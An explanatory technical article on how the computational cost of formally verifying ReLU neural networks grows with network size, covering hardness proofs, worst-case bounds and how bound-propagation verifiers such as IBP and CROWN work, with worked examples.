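# The computational cost of formally verifying neural networks as they grow

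## What it means to verify a neural network

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers have applied it for decades to computer chips, and later to compilers and operating-system kernels. For a neural network, it means proving that the outputs satisfy a stated property for every input in a given set, including untested inputs. Interest in such proofs grew as people began using neural networks in driving, avionics and medical diagnosis, where one wrong output can injure someone. Whether these proofs are feasible for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, depends largely on how the computation they require grows with the size of the network.

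### A network as a formula

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula whose constants come from training. In the simplest kind, a feed-forward network, numbers pass through layers in a fixed order, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), define a layer by a matrix of weights A, a vector of constants b (the biases) and an activation function f. The layer turns its input x into f(Ax + b), which means that each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, adds its bias and applies f.

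Most networks that researchers have verified use an activation function called ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without any activation function, the whole network reduces to a single linear formula, and the verification question becomes, as Bollig notes, a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. With ReLU, each unit can be on or off, depending on the input.

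A very small network illustrates most of what follows. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1. Its hidden layer computes z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and its output is y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). For the input (0.5, −0.2), z1 is 0.3 and z2 is 0.7, so y is 1. For (−0.5, 0.8), z1 is again 0.3 but z2 is −1.3, which ReLU turns into 0, so y is 0.3.

It can be hard to work out by hand what even a very small neural network computes. Bollig gives two networks of the same shape, with two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. One has only 1, 0 and −1 as weights and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, which make it much less clear what it computes. It outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), but 96.55 for (93, 4), which is more than 3.5 above the larger input. Anyone who saw only the first three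 outputs would guess that the network returns the larger input to within about 0.2.

### The question a verifier answers

A property is a claim about a network's outputs that must hold for every input in a stated set. A specification expresses the property in a form a computer can use, as a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs. If the network computes the function f, verifying the property means determining whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) defines the problem this way, with X and Y as regions bounded by flat faces.

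*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes verifiers as searching in practice for a counterexample, which is an input x in X whose output f(x) falls outside Y. If the verifier can show that no counterexample exists, the property holds.

For the small network and the property "y is at most 2.5", X is the square of all input pairs between −1 and 1, and Y is every number up to 2.5. A tester might run the network on a grid of 441 points spaced 0.1 apart across the square. The largest output would be 2, all along the edge where x1 = 1, which is well below 2.5. This would not prove the property, because the square contains infinitely many other points.

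Testing only the grid points can miss large changes in the output between them. Suppose we add three more ReLU units to the output: 300·ReLU(x1 − 0.54) − 600·ReLU(x1 − 0.55) + 300·ReLU(x1 − 0.56). Together they form a spike that reaches 3 at x1 = 0.55 and is zero except where x1 lies between 0.54 and 0.56. The altered network agrees with the original on all 441 grid points, yet its output for the input (0.55, 0) is 4.1. Random sampling can also miss the spike. The spike covers 1% of the square, so 100 random points all miss it about 37% of the time, and far more points could still miss a narrower spike.

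Anyone who reads the original weights can see that they contain no such spike, but this involves reasoning about the formula instead of sampling it, and a proof begins with that reasoning. A grid can be part of a proof if there is a guaranteed limit on how far the output can move between neighbouring points. That limit has to come from the weights, and the number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of inputs. With 21 values per input, two inputs need 441 points and ten need almost 17 trillion, while a small photograph has hundreds of inputs.

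For classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, researchers most often study local robustness. A network is locally robust at a correctly labeled input x0 if it gives the same label to every x within a distance ε of x0. When ε limits the change to each pixel separately, the set X is a box with one dimension for every pixel. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm observe in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) that certifying robustness then amounts to asking whether the box contains an input that leads to a wrong decision. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign covers only that photograph and its close variants, so the next photograph needs a new proof.

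A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property or find a counterexample. It returns "proven", "violated" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Useful incomplete verifiers compute a range that certainly contains the network's outputs but may be too wide. For the small network, a guarantee that y never exceeds 4 would be correct but would leave open whether y ever exceeds 2.5. Completeness also guarantees less in practice, because real runs have a time limit and a complete verifier that reaches it returns "unknown". In published results, long computation times usually show up as these "unknown" results rather than as errors.

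### What "hard" means here

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. If that power is two, doubling the size quadruples the work. Exponential growth is much faster. If a problem of size n takes 2 to the power n steps, doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies the work by about a million billion.

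NP is a class of yes-or-no questions. A question belongs to it if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it takes to find. "Does this network have a counterexample?" is such a question. The certificate is the counterexample itself, and checking it means running the network once. (The counterexample must also be short enough to write down, and Bournez and colleagues cite a classical result that guarantees this for ReLU networks.)

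coNP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short certificate. "Does the property hold for all x in X?" belongs there, since one counterexample settles a "no". For a "yes" nobody knows of a certificate that is always short, and most specialists doubt that there is one. The practical upshot is a lopsided situation. If a verifier reports a violation, anyone can confirm it in moments by running the network. If it reports a proof, the only record may be a case-by-case argument of enormous length.

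A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete, and coNP-complete problems are the hardest ones in coNP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproven.

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, a result proved by translating logic problems into networks. Deciding whether no counterexample exists is coNP-complete. Papers use either label for verification, depending on which question they mean. Vorobyov and Ilyushin call robustness verification NP-complete, while *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) classes it as coNP-complete. Bollig proves both results. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) gives a similar pair for networks with a single input: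 deciding whether the output is 0 anywhere on an interval is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is at least 1/2 everywhere is coNP-complete. The distinction hardly matters for running time, because a program that can always decide whether a counterexample exists also decides whether the property holds.

The NP-completeness theorem concerns the worst case. If NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then for every complete verifier there are networks and properties on which its running time grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the input. The theorem does not identify these cases or establish how often they occur in practice.

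Satisfiability (SAT), the best-known NP-complete problem, asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT solvers routinely handle real-world formulas with millions of variables, according to *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance* (2017), or tens of millions, according to *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* (2021). Yet *Advancing Stochastic 3-SAT Solvers by Dissipating Oversatisfied Constraints* (2025) finds that random formulas of a critically hard kind become difficult at much smaller sizes, even for Kissat, the solver that won all the main tracks of the 2024 competition. A formula's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. The usual explanation is that practical formulas have structure that solvers exploit, but according to the 2021 paper, more than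 two decades of work have not produced a satisfactory mathematical account of it.

NP-hardness alone does not rule out practical verification. A network trained on real data may well be closer to an industrial SAT formula than to a hard random one. But the success of SAT solvers on industrial formulas may not carry over to neural networks, so the difficulty of verification has to be measured on actual networks.

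### Three kinds of cost

The most obvious resource that verification uses is compute time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that a complete verifier needs exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete one finishes in polynomial time but may return only "unknown". A user can therefore get more certainty by allowing more time, up to a point.

Memory also limits verification, in some ways more strictly than time does. A slow run may still finish overnight, but a run that needs more memory than the machine has will fail. The leading methods keep the network's weights on a graphics processor, along with tables of numbers used to bound its outputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured memory use on a network with 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights took up about 4 gigabytes, and computing guaranteed bounds for a batch of 2,048 inputs took nearly 27 gigabytes at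 the peak.

Someone also has to write a specification before any verifier can start. For the small network, this took one line. For a classifier that tells dogs from cats, Bollig points out, the natural requirement is that it should recognise a dog as a dog, but defining mathematically which pictures show a dog is extraordinarily difficult. Someone who could do so would probably not need the network. People can specify narrower properties, such as robustness and fairness. A fairness specification might require that two loan applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender get the same decision. When a network controls a machine, the specification may also have to cover behaviour over time, such as requiring a variable that reaches a critical threshold to fall below it again soon afterwards.

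Faster processors do little to shorten the work of writing a specification. The amount of work seems more likely to depend on how many different things people need the system to do than on its number of weights. A model that writes software and answers medical questions has far more requirements than a controller with one job. A proof covers only what the specification states, so even a correct proof offers no protection if the specification states the wrong property.

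The time, memory and specification work needed for verification could grow more slowly than the models, or faster. If they grew at the same rate, a developer with the resources to train a model could probably verify it too. If they grow faster, each new generation of models will have more behaviour that nobody has proven safe.

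## Complexity proofs: why exact verification is hard in the worst case

The proofs that ReLU verification is NP-hard are reductions. A reduction is a fast procedure that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. If the first problem is NP-hard, so is the second, because a fast method for the second would also solve the first. The proofs usually start from 3-SAT, which asks whether a formula's variables can be set to make it true. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or", and it is true when every clause is true.

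### The first proof and its repair

When Guy Katz and colleagues introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, they also showed how to build a neural network from a 3-SAT formula. Sälzer and Lange (2021) went through the construction piece by piece in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The negation of x becomes 1 − x. A clause whose literals have the values a, b and c becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the clause values, so for a formula with m clauses it equals m exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. Deciding whether the output can reach m therefore also decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

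This works for inputs of 0 and 1, but a network also accepts every number in between. Katz and colleagues tried to force each input x close to 0 or 1 by adding a small circuit that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a very small ε, and requiring its output to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every number from 0 to 1 meets this requirement. For example, x = 2ε gives an output of 0.

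If every input is 1/2, every literal is also 1/2, so the three literals in each clause add up to 1.5 and every clause outputs 1. The total is therefore m even for an unsatisfiable formula. Sälzer and Lange's replacement circuit computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, and they require the result to be zero, which happens only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues published a slightly different repair in an extended version of their paper.

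NP-completeness also requires the problem to belong to NP, and the 2017 proof had another gap here. It used the counterexample as the certificate without showing that a short one exists whenever the property is violated. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once that list is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the whole network is linear. A linear program then determines in polynomial time whether some input fits the list and violates the property. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) later used the same argument to show that a short counterexample exists, since a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution that is short to write down.

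The difficulty therefore comes from the number of ReLUs. A network with k ReLUs has at most 2^k on-off lists, so ten ReLUs require at most 1,024 linear programs, while 100 could require about 10^30. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time no matter how many inputs and linear units the network has. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound to search these lists without visiting all of them.

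Sälzer and Lange showed that verification is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. They also proved it for networks whose weights and biases take only three values: one negative number, zero and one positive number.

Verification also remains hard when the input set is small. *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The network has one input for each node. For each edge of weight w between nodes i and j, its output includes the term w·(ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)), which equals w times the distance between xi and xj. Setting some nodes to 1 and the rest to 0 makes the output equal to the total weight of the edges between the two groups. Deciding whether any split of the nodes gives a positive total is NP-complete.

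This network has no biases, so halving all its inputs halves its output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to the origin as one likes, and a suitable choice of biases moves the origin to the centre of any given box. Verification is therefore coNP-hard for every input set with some interior, however small. For local robustness, this means that a smaller ε does not remove the worst case. (The 2024 paper describes the case of one hidden layer and one output as open until then, although Sälzer and Lange had claimed a version of it in 2021.)

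### One reduction in full

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, gives a reduction that is short enough to check by hand. It again has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. The value ℓ of a literal is x for a plain variable and 1 − x for a negated one. Each clause gets four ReLUs:

- three literal units, each computing ReLU(ℓ − 1/2) for one of the literals, with output weight 2/3;
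- one overflow unit, computing ReLU(L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, with output weight −1.

The network's output is the sum over all clauses. For the single clause "x1 or x2 or x3", the calculation runs as follows.

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Literal units, weighted | Overflow unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
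| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |

A false clause contributes 0, and a true clause contributes 1/3 whether one, two or three of its literals are true, because the overflow unit subtracts the surplus. The last row is the point that made the 2017 construction fail, and here it scores worse than any true-or-false assignment.

For the reduction to work, no fractional input may ever beat the best assignment. Let δ be the distance from a variable to the nearest whole number, so that δ is 0.2 for both 0.2 and 0.8. A weighted literal unit then contributes exactly (ℓ − δ)/3. If ℓ is at least 1/2, δ is 1 − ℓ and the expression equals (2/3)(ℓ − 1/2). If ℓ is less than 1/2, δ equals ℓ and the contribution is zero. With D for the sum of the three δ values in a clause, the literal units add up to L − D/3. Subtracting the overflow unit leaves

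clause output = min(L, 1/3) − D/3.

No clause can therefore contribute more than 1/3. We can round every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with 1/2 rounding up. If the rounded values make a clause true, it contributes exactly 1/3, which is at least as much as before. If they make it false, all three of its literal values were at most 1/2 before rounding, so each ℓ was equal to its δ, L was D/3, and the clause contributed at most 0. After rounding, it contributes exactly 0. Rounding therefore never lowers the output of any clause, so some assignment of true and false attains the maximum of the whole network.

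The maximum output is therefore (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Soltanalian derives the same expression by summing over all the clauses at once. Soltanalian also compares it with the maxima that an optimisation program found for 18 random formulas, whose networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs. The two agreed to within rounding error.

A verifier can solve a formula by checking whether the output of the network built from it is always at most (m − 1/2)/3. If the formula is satisfiable, the output reaches m/3 for some input, so the property fails, and rounding any counterexample gives a satisfying assignment. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the output never exceeds (m − 1)/3, so the property holds.

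Soltanalian illustrates how little may separate the two cases with two eight-clause formulas on three variables. Each formula gives a network with 32 ReLUs. The first formula contains every possible clause, from "x1 or x2 or x3" to "not x1 or not x2 or not x3". Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the network's maximum output is 7/3 and the property "the output is at most 2.5" holds. The second formula replaces "x1 or x2 or x3" with a copy of another clause. Setting every variable to false now satisfies all eight clauses, so the maximum rises to 8/3 and the property fails.

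A 3-SAT formula with three variables has only eight possible assignments, which are easy to try, but a formula with 300 variables has about 10^90. A verifier that handled every network that encodes a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

### Width, inputs and depth

A network can grow by having more units in each layer, more layers or more inputs. These affect the worst-case difficulty of verification very differently, and NP-hardness alone does not show which of them makes verification hard.

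Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line when there are two inputs. The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), has two such lines, which cut the square of inputs into four regions. The network is linear inside each region. Where both ReLUs are on, y is 2·x1, which is at most 2. Where only one is on, y is x1 + x2 or x1 − x2, which is also at most 2. Where both are off, y is 0. These four checks prove that y is at most 2.5 on the whole square.

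Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, analyse this method for networks of any size. Suppose a network has d inputs and l layers, made up of l − 1 hidden layers with at most n neurons each and an output layer. The first hidden layer cuts the input space into at most about n^d regions, and each later hidden layer can cut every existing region into up to about n^d smaller ones. The hidden layers together can therefore produce up to about n^((l−1)d) regions, and the method solves linear programs on each of them.

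The table varies the three quantities in turn. It ignores constant factors and makes the very optimistic assumption that a computer can process a billion regions per second.

| Neurons per layer (n) | Layers (l) | Inputs (d) | Regions, at most about | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 10^6 | 0.001 seconds |
| 200 | 2 | 3 | 8 × 10^6 | 0.008 seconds |
| 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
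| 100 | 2 | 6 | 10^12 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 12 | 10^24 | 32 million years |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 10^24 | 32 million years |

Making the layer a hundred times wider increases the bound no more than going from three inputs to six. In the bound, the number of neurons n is raised to a power that depends on the numbers of inputs and layers. If those are fixed, the bound is polynomial in the width, but it still grows quickly when the exponent is large. With 12 inputs and one hidden layer, for example, doubling the width multiplies the bound by 4,096.

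For images, the bound n^d overstates the cost. A hidden layer of 100 ReLUs has at most 2^100 on-off patterns, or about 10^30, however many pixels feed into it. With n = 100, n^d exceeds that number once there are more than about 15 inputs, and 2^n becomes the tighter bound.

Froese and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can do much better than enumerating regions if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. This hypothesis is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT has a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the number of variables. It is a stronger assumption than the usual one that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, and both are unproven.

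Such a result requires hard networks with few inputs, but the 3-SAT reductions above use one input per variable, so their hard networks have many. Froese and colleagues instead start from the problem of finding k nodes, one of each colour, that are all connected to one another in a graph whose nodes have k colours. Their network has only k inputs. Each node has its own whole number, and setting an input to a node's number selects that node.

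The network checks the selection with spikes of height 1, each made of three ReLUs. For each colour, it has a spike at the number of every node of that colour. For each pair of colours, it has a spike at each sum that corresponds to an edge between them. The node numbers must have pairwise sums that are all different, as 1, 2, 4 and 8 do, or one sum could stand for two different pairs of nodes. With three colours, the output gains one point for each node and one for each connection, so it reaches 6 if the graph has three nodes of different colours that are all connected to each other, and otherwise never exceeds 5.

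In a graph with 1,000 nodes in ten equal colour groups, there are 100^10, or 10^20, ways to choose one node of each colour. The network encodes this search with ten inputs and one hidden layer. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the exponent in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to k, the number of colours, and the same is true for the number of inputs.

Depth can take the place of inputs. A single input such as 472 can encode the three choices 4, 7 and 2, and Froese and colleagues build layers that extract the digits one at a time. Verification is therefore NP-hard even with one input if the number of layers is unlimited, which agrees with the single-input result in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*. Froese and colleagues also show that if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm whose exponent grows like l + d can work for all networks. For ten inputs and ten hidden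 layers, l + d is 21, while the exponent (l − 1)d is 100.

An "essentially optimal" running time might still be improved. Froese and colleagues do not know whether some algorithm could run in about n^(cd) steps with c below 1. For a layer of 100 neurons and six inputs, halving the exponent would cut 10^12 regions to 10^6. This would be a huge practical gain and would not contradict the theorem.

The cost also depends on the property. A network is injective if two different inputs never produce the same output. Froese and colleagues showed in 2024 that checking this for a single layer of ReLUs with d inputs takes about (d + 1)^d steps times a polynomial. With three inputs, the first factor is 64 for a layer of any width. For the basic verification question of whether the output can be positive, the 2026 results rule out any running time that similarly splits into a factor depending only on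 d and a polynomial, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

### Approximate answers

An upper bound on a network's largest output can be enough to verify a property. If the property is "y is at most 2.5" and the true maximum is 2, a bound of 2.4 proves it. Incomplete verifiers compute such bounds in polynomial time, but it is a separate question whether any fast method can also guarantee that its bounds are close to the true maximum.

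Froese and colleagues prove that approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. For the networks in their proof, it is already hard to decide whether the maximum is positive. Even an estimate guaranteed to be within a factor of 1,000 of the true maximum would show whether it is above zero, so computing that estimate is hard too.

This result depends on maxima at or near zero, where a multiplicative guarantee is very demanding. Soltanalian's construction shows that approximating the maximum is also hard when it is far from zero. It uses a theorem by Johan Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from those in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. For 3,000 clauses, the network has 12,000 ReLUs, and its maximum is exactly 1,000 in the first case and at most 900 in the second. A method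 that always returned an upper limit no more than 10% above the true maximum would distinguish the two cases, because it would return at least 1,000 in the first and at most 990 in the second. No polynomial-time method can therefore offer that guarantee for all ReLU networks unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. A polynomial-time method may still produce tight limits for many networks.

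### Attempts to avoid the hardness

The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, with exact values such as 2/3 and −1 that training never produces. Perhaps the hard cases would disappear if every weight changed slightly. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programming is slow on certain artificial problems but fast in practice. Smoothed analysis explains this by adding random noise to the numbers in a problem chosen by an adversary, then measuring the average running time over the noise.

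Soltanalian applies the same test to verification. An adversary picks the network, and each weight and bias then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every such network unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time with a small chance of error, which most specialists doubt.

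The proof relies on the gap between 1,000 and 900 in the example with 3,000 clauses. A threshold of 950 leaves a margin of 50 on either side. Soltanalian estimates that the noise moves the output by at most about 27 on average, even if all the small errors push in the same direction. The margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the noise almost never changes the answer, however large the formula. Someone with a fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore build the network, add the noise and run the verifier to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

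The argument depends on the gap. Soltanalian compared networks in which every block of 32 ReLUs contributes to the gap with networks in which only one block does. In the first kind, the proof's guarantee held half of the time at a noise level near 0.0011, from one block to 128. In the second, that noise level fell from about 0.0012 to less than 0.00001 as blocks were added. So when a hard network's answer depends on a single clause, less noise is enough to break the guarantee as the network grows, and noise may well make the network easy to verify.

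This is a single-author technical report, and Soltanalian made substantial use of large language models to explore the proof and draft the text. The four-ReLU construction can be checked in a few lines, as above. The noise theorem has more steps and deserves more caution, although Soltanalian points out that the graph-cut networks of the 2024 paper give another way to reach a similar result. Even if the theorem is correct, it covers only small noise added to the worst possible network, with the input box and the threshold unchanged.

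Real computers do not use exact real numbers. Verification can become harder when a network instead uses fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has a set number of bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is a formula about the bits of the inputs and outputs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. It contains all of NP, and most specialists believe that it is larger.

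For a network that uses 8-bit numbers, a counterexample takes eight bits per input, and anyone can check it by running the network, so the search for one remains in NP. Harder cases can arise when the number of bits is part of the problem. Writing "1,000,000 bits" takes only a few characters, but a counterexample of that width is far longer than the description of the problem. Fixed-width arithmetic on ordinary hardware therefore does not make verification harder than NP, but it does not remove NP-hardness in general either.

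Suppose a chip stores each weight only to within some tolerance, and the property must hold for every combination of weights within the tolerances. Verification is then at least as hard as before, because ordinary verification is the special case in which all the tolerances are zero. If each weight varies independently and is used only once, deciding whether a counterexample exists is still in NP. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input y is positive, their product can be any number between 0.9y and 1.1y, and two linear conditions express that range. Once the signs of the inputs and the on-off list are fixed, a linear program can again look for a counterexample.

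Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to verify in theory than ReLU networks. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied whether any input sequence makes an encoder, a transformer that reads an entire sequence, give a particular answer. For the idealised encoders common in theoretical work, this question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. ReLU verification is decidable because solving a finite number of linear programs always settles it.

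With fixed-width arithmetic, the question about encoders becomes decidable, but it is NEXPTIME-hard in some of the cases studied. NEXPTIME is like NP except that certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. Mathematicians have proved, without relying on any conjecture, that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

A deployed model has finite precision and a limit on input length, so its set of possible inputs is finite and verification is decidable. But that set can be far too large to check exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are about 10^4,699 sequences of 1,000 tokens.

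### Worst-case networks and trained ones

Researchers built the hard networks in these proofs by hand from clauses, graph edges and spikes, rather than training them on data. Sälzer and Lange remark that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness, such as having a hidden layer and both positive and negative weights. This places practical networks in a class that contains hard cases, but does not show that they are hard to verify themselves. The industrial formulas that SAT solvers routinely handle also belong to a class that contains hard cases.

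The theorems concern how verification time grows with network size, so they set no minimum time for any particular network. A complete verifier could take exponential time in the worst case and still finish within a minute on every network its users care about.

It is less clear what would make a trained network easier to verify. Froese and colleagues note that sparse connections and small weights are not enough, since the ReLUs in their one-hidden-layer networks already have only a few incoming weights of moderate size. One would have to assume that the network has few linear regions and that these are easy to list, but Froese and colleagues do not know which natural assumptions would ensure this or whether trained networks satisfy them. They see more promise in special architectures and in training methods that make verification easier. For input-convex networks, which allow no negative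 weights after the first layer, they give a polynomial-time method for calculating one standard measure of how fast the output can change.

Many ReLUs may be stable, meaning that their inputs keep the same sign throughout the input set. If a verifier can establish this for a ReLU, it does not need to consider both the on and off cases. Only unstable ReLUs, whose inputs can be negative or positive within the set, add to the number of on-off lists. A network with 10,000 ReLUs of which 20 are unstable needs at most about a million linear programs, while one with 200 ReLUs that are all unstable could need about 10^60. The larger network may be far easier to verify if the verifier can identify the stable ReLUs with little computation.

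## How verifiers work and what each step costs

Most leading verifiers start with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on the network's output for the whole input set at once. If those limits are too wide to settle whether the property holds, the verifier moves on to branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and computes new limits for each. The small network from the first section shows how this works.

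### A proof on the small network

As before, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2 and y = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The property to verify is that y is at most 2.5, which is true because the maximum of y is 2.

The simplest calculation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each number in the network. Both z1 and z2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. The upper limit of 4 is correct but useless here. The calculation allows z1 and z2 to both be 2 at once, but z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where z2 is 0.

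A better calculation bounds each ReLU with a straight line. For every z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is at most 0.5(z + 2), a line that meets the ReLU at both ends of the range. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ 0.5(z1 + 2) + 0.5(z2 + 2) = 0.5(z1 + z2) + 2 = x1 + 2.

The x2 terms cancel because the formula still expresses z1 and z2 in terms of the inputs. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. This bound is closer to the true maximum, but it does not prove the property either.

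The verifier now splits on the sign of z1. If z1 is negative, the first ReLU outputs 0, so y is just ReLU(z2), which is at most 2. That case is settled. If z1 is zero or more, the first ReLU outputs z1 itself, and the line for the second gives y ≤ z1 + 0.5(z2 + 2) = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1. This still reaches 3 at the input (1, 1), so the verifier splits again, this time on z2:

- If z1 and z2 are both at least 0, y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
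- If z1 is at least 0 and z2 is negative, y = z1, which is at most 2.

The three final cases cover every input, and y is at most 2 in each, so the property holds. The region-by-region proof in the previous section needed four cases. The saving is small here, but on a large network, proving one case early, as with negative z1, can eliminate an enormous number of combinations.

Splitting an input can work even better. For x1 up to 0.5, the earlier limit x1 + 2 is at most 2.5. For x1 between 0.5 and 1, both z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2, and the line for this narrower range is 0.8(z + 0.5). The two lines add up to 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4, so two cases are enough. This approach suits networks with few inputs, because halving the range of every input once creates 2^d boxes for d inputs, or about 10^236 boxes for a 784-pixel image.

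### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends the first calculation to networks of any size. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, give a formula for it that uses the middle and half-width of each range. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. Let c = (l + u)/2 be the midpoints and r = (u − l)/2 the half-widths. Then the layer's values before activation lie between

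Wc + b − |W|r and Wc + b + |W|r,

where W holds the weights, b the biases, and |W| is W with every minus sign removed. Applying ReLU to both limits gives the input range for the next layer.

In a network of L dense layers with h units each, every unit receives the output of every unit in the layer before, so running the network once on an ordinary input (a forward pass) takes about Lh² multiplications. IBP needs two matrix products per layer, one with W and one with |W|, so it takes about as much computation as two forward passes and is feasible for any network of this kind that can be run.

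### Linear bounds

CROWN extends the second calculation. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced it as a way to bound the output by a linear function of the input. It requires lower and upper limits, l and u, on the value z entering each ReLU. If l is at least 0, ReLU(z) = z, and if u is at most 0, ReLU(z) = 0, so no approximation is necessary. For an unstable ReLU, CROWN uses two lines:

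a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with a anywhere from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit, it replaces each ReLU that has a positive coefficient with its upper line, and each ReLU that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear function of the values z in that layer. Since these are themselves weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, CROWN substitutes those sums and repeats the step one layer further down. It ends with an expression g·x + d in the original inputs x. If each input may move by at most ε from a centre x0, the largest value of this expression is

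g·x0 + d + ε(|g1| + |g2| + ...).

For the small network, g is (1, 0), d is 2, x0 is (0, 0) and ε is 1, which gives 3 as before.

The method also works for other activation functions if one line stays above the function and another below it over the relevant range. Zhang and colleagues derived such lines for tanh and sigmoid, two smooth S-shaped functions, and found that networks using them took only about 20% longer to bound than ReLU networks.

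The slope a of the lower line can be chosen freely. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 when u ≥ |l| and to 0 otherwise, because this minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. Their rule let them certify input changes up to 26% larger than an earlier method that made the two lines parallel. But the smallest area does not always give the best bound. In the small network u and |l| are both 2, so the rule sets a = 1, and the lower bound becomes y ≥ z1 + z2 = 2·x1, which can be as low as −2. With a = 0 the bound is 0, the true minimum.

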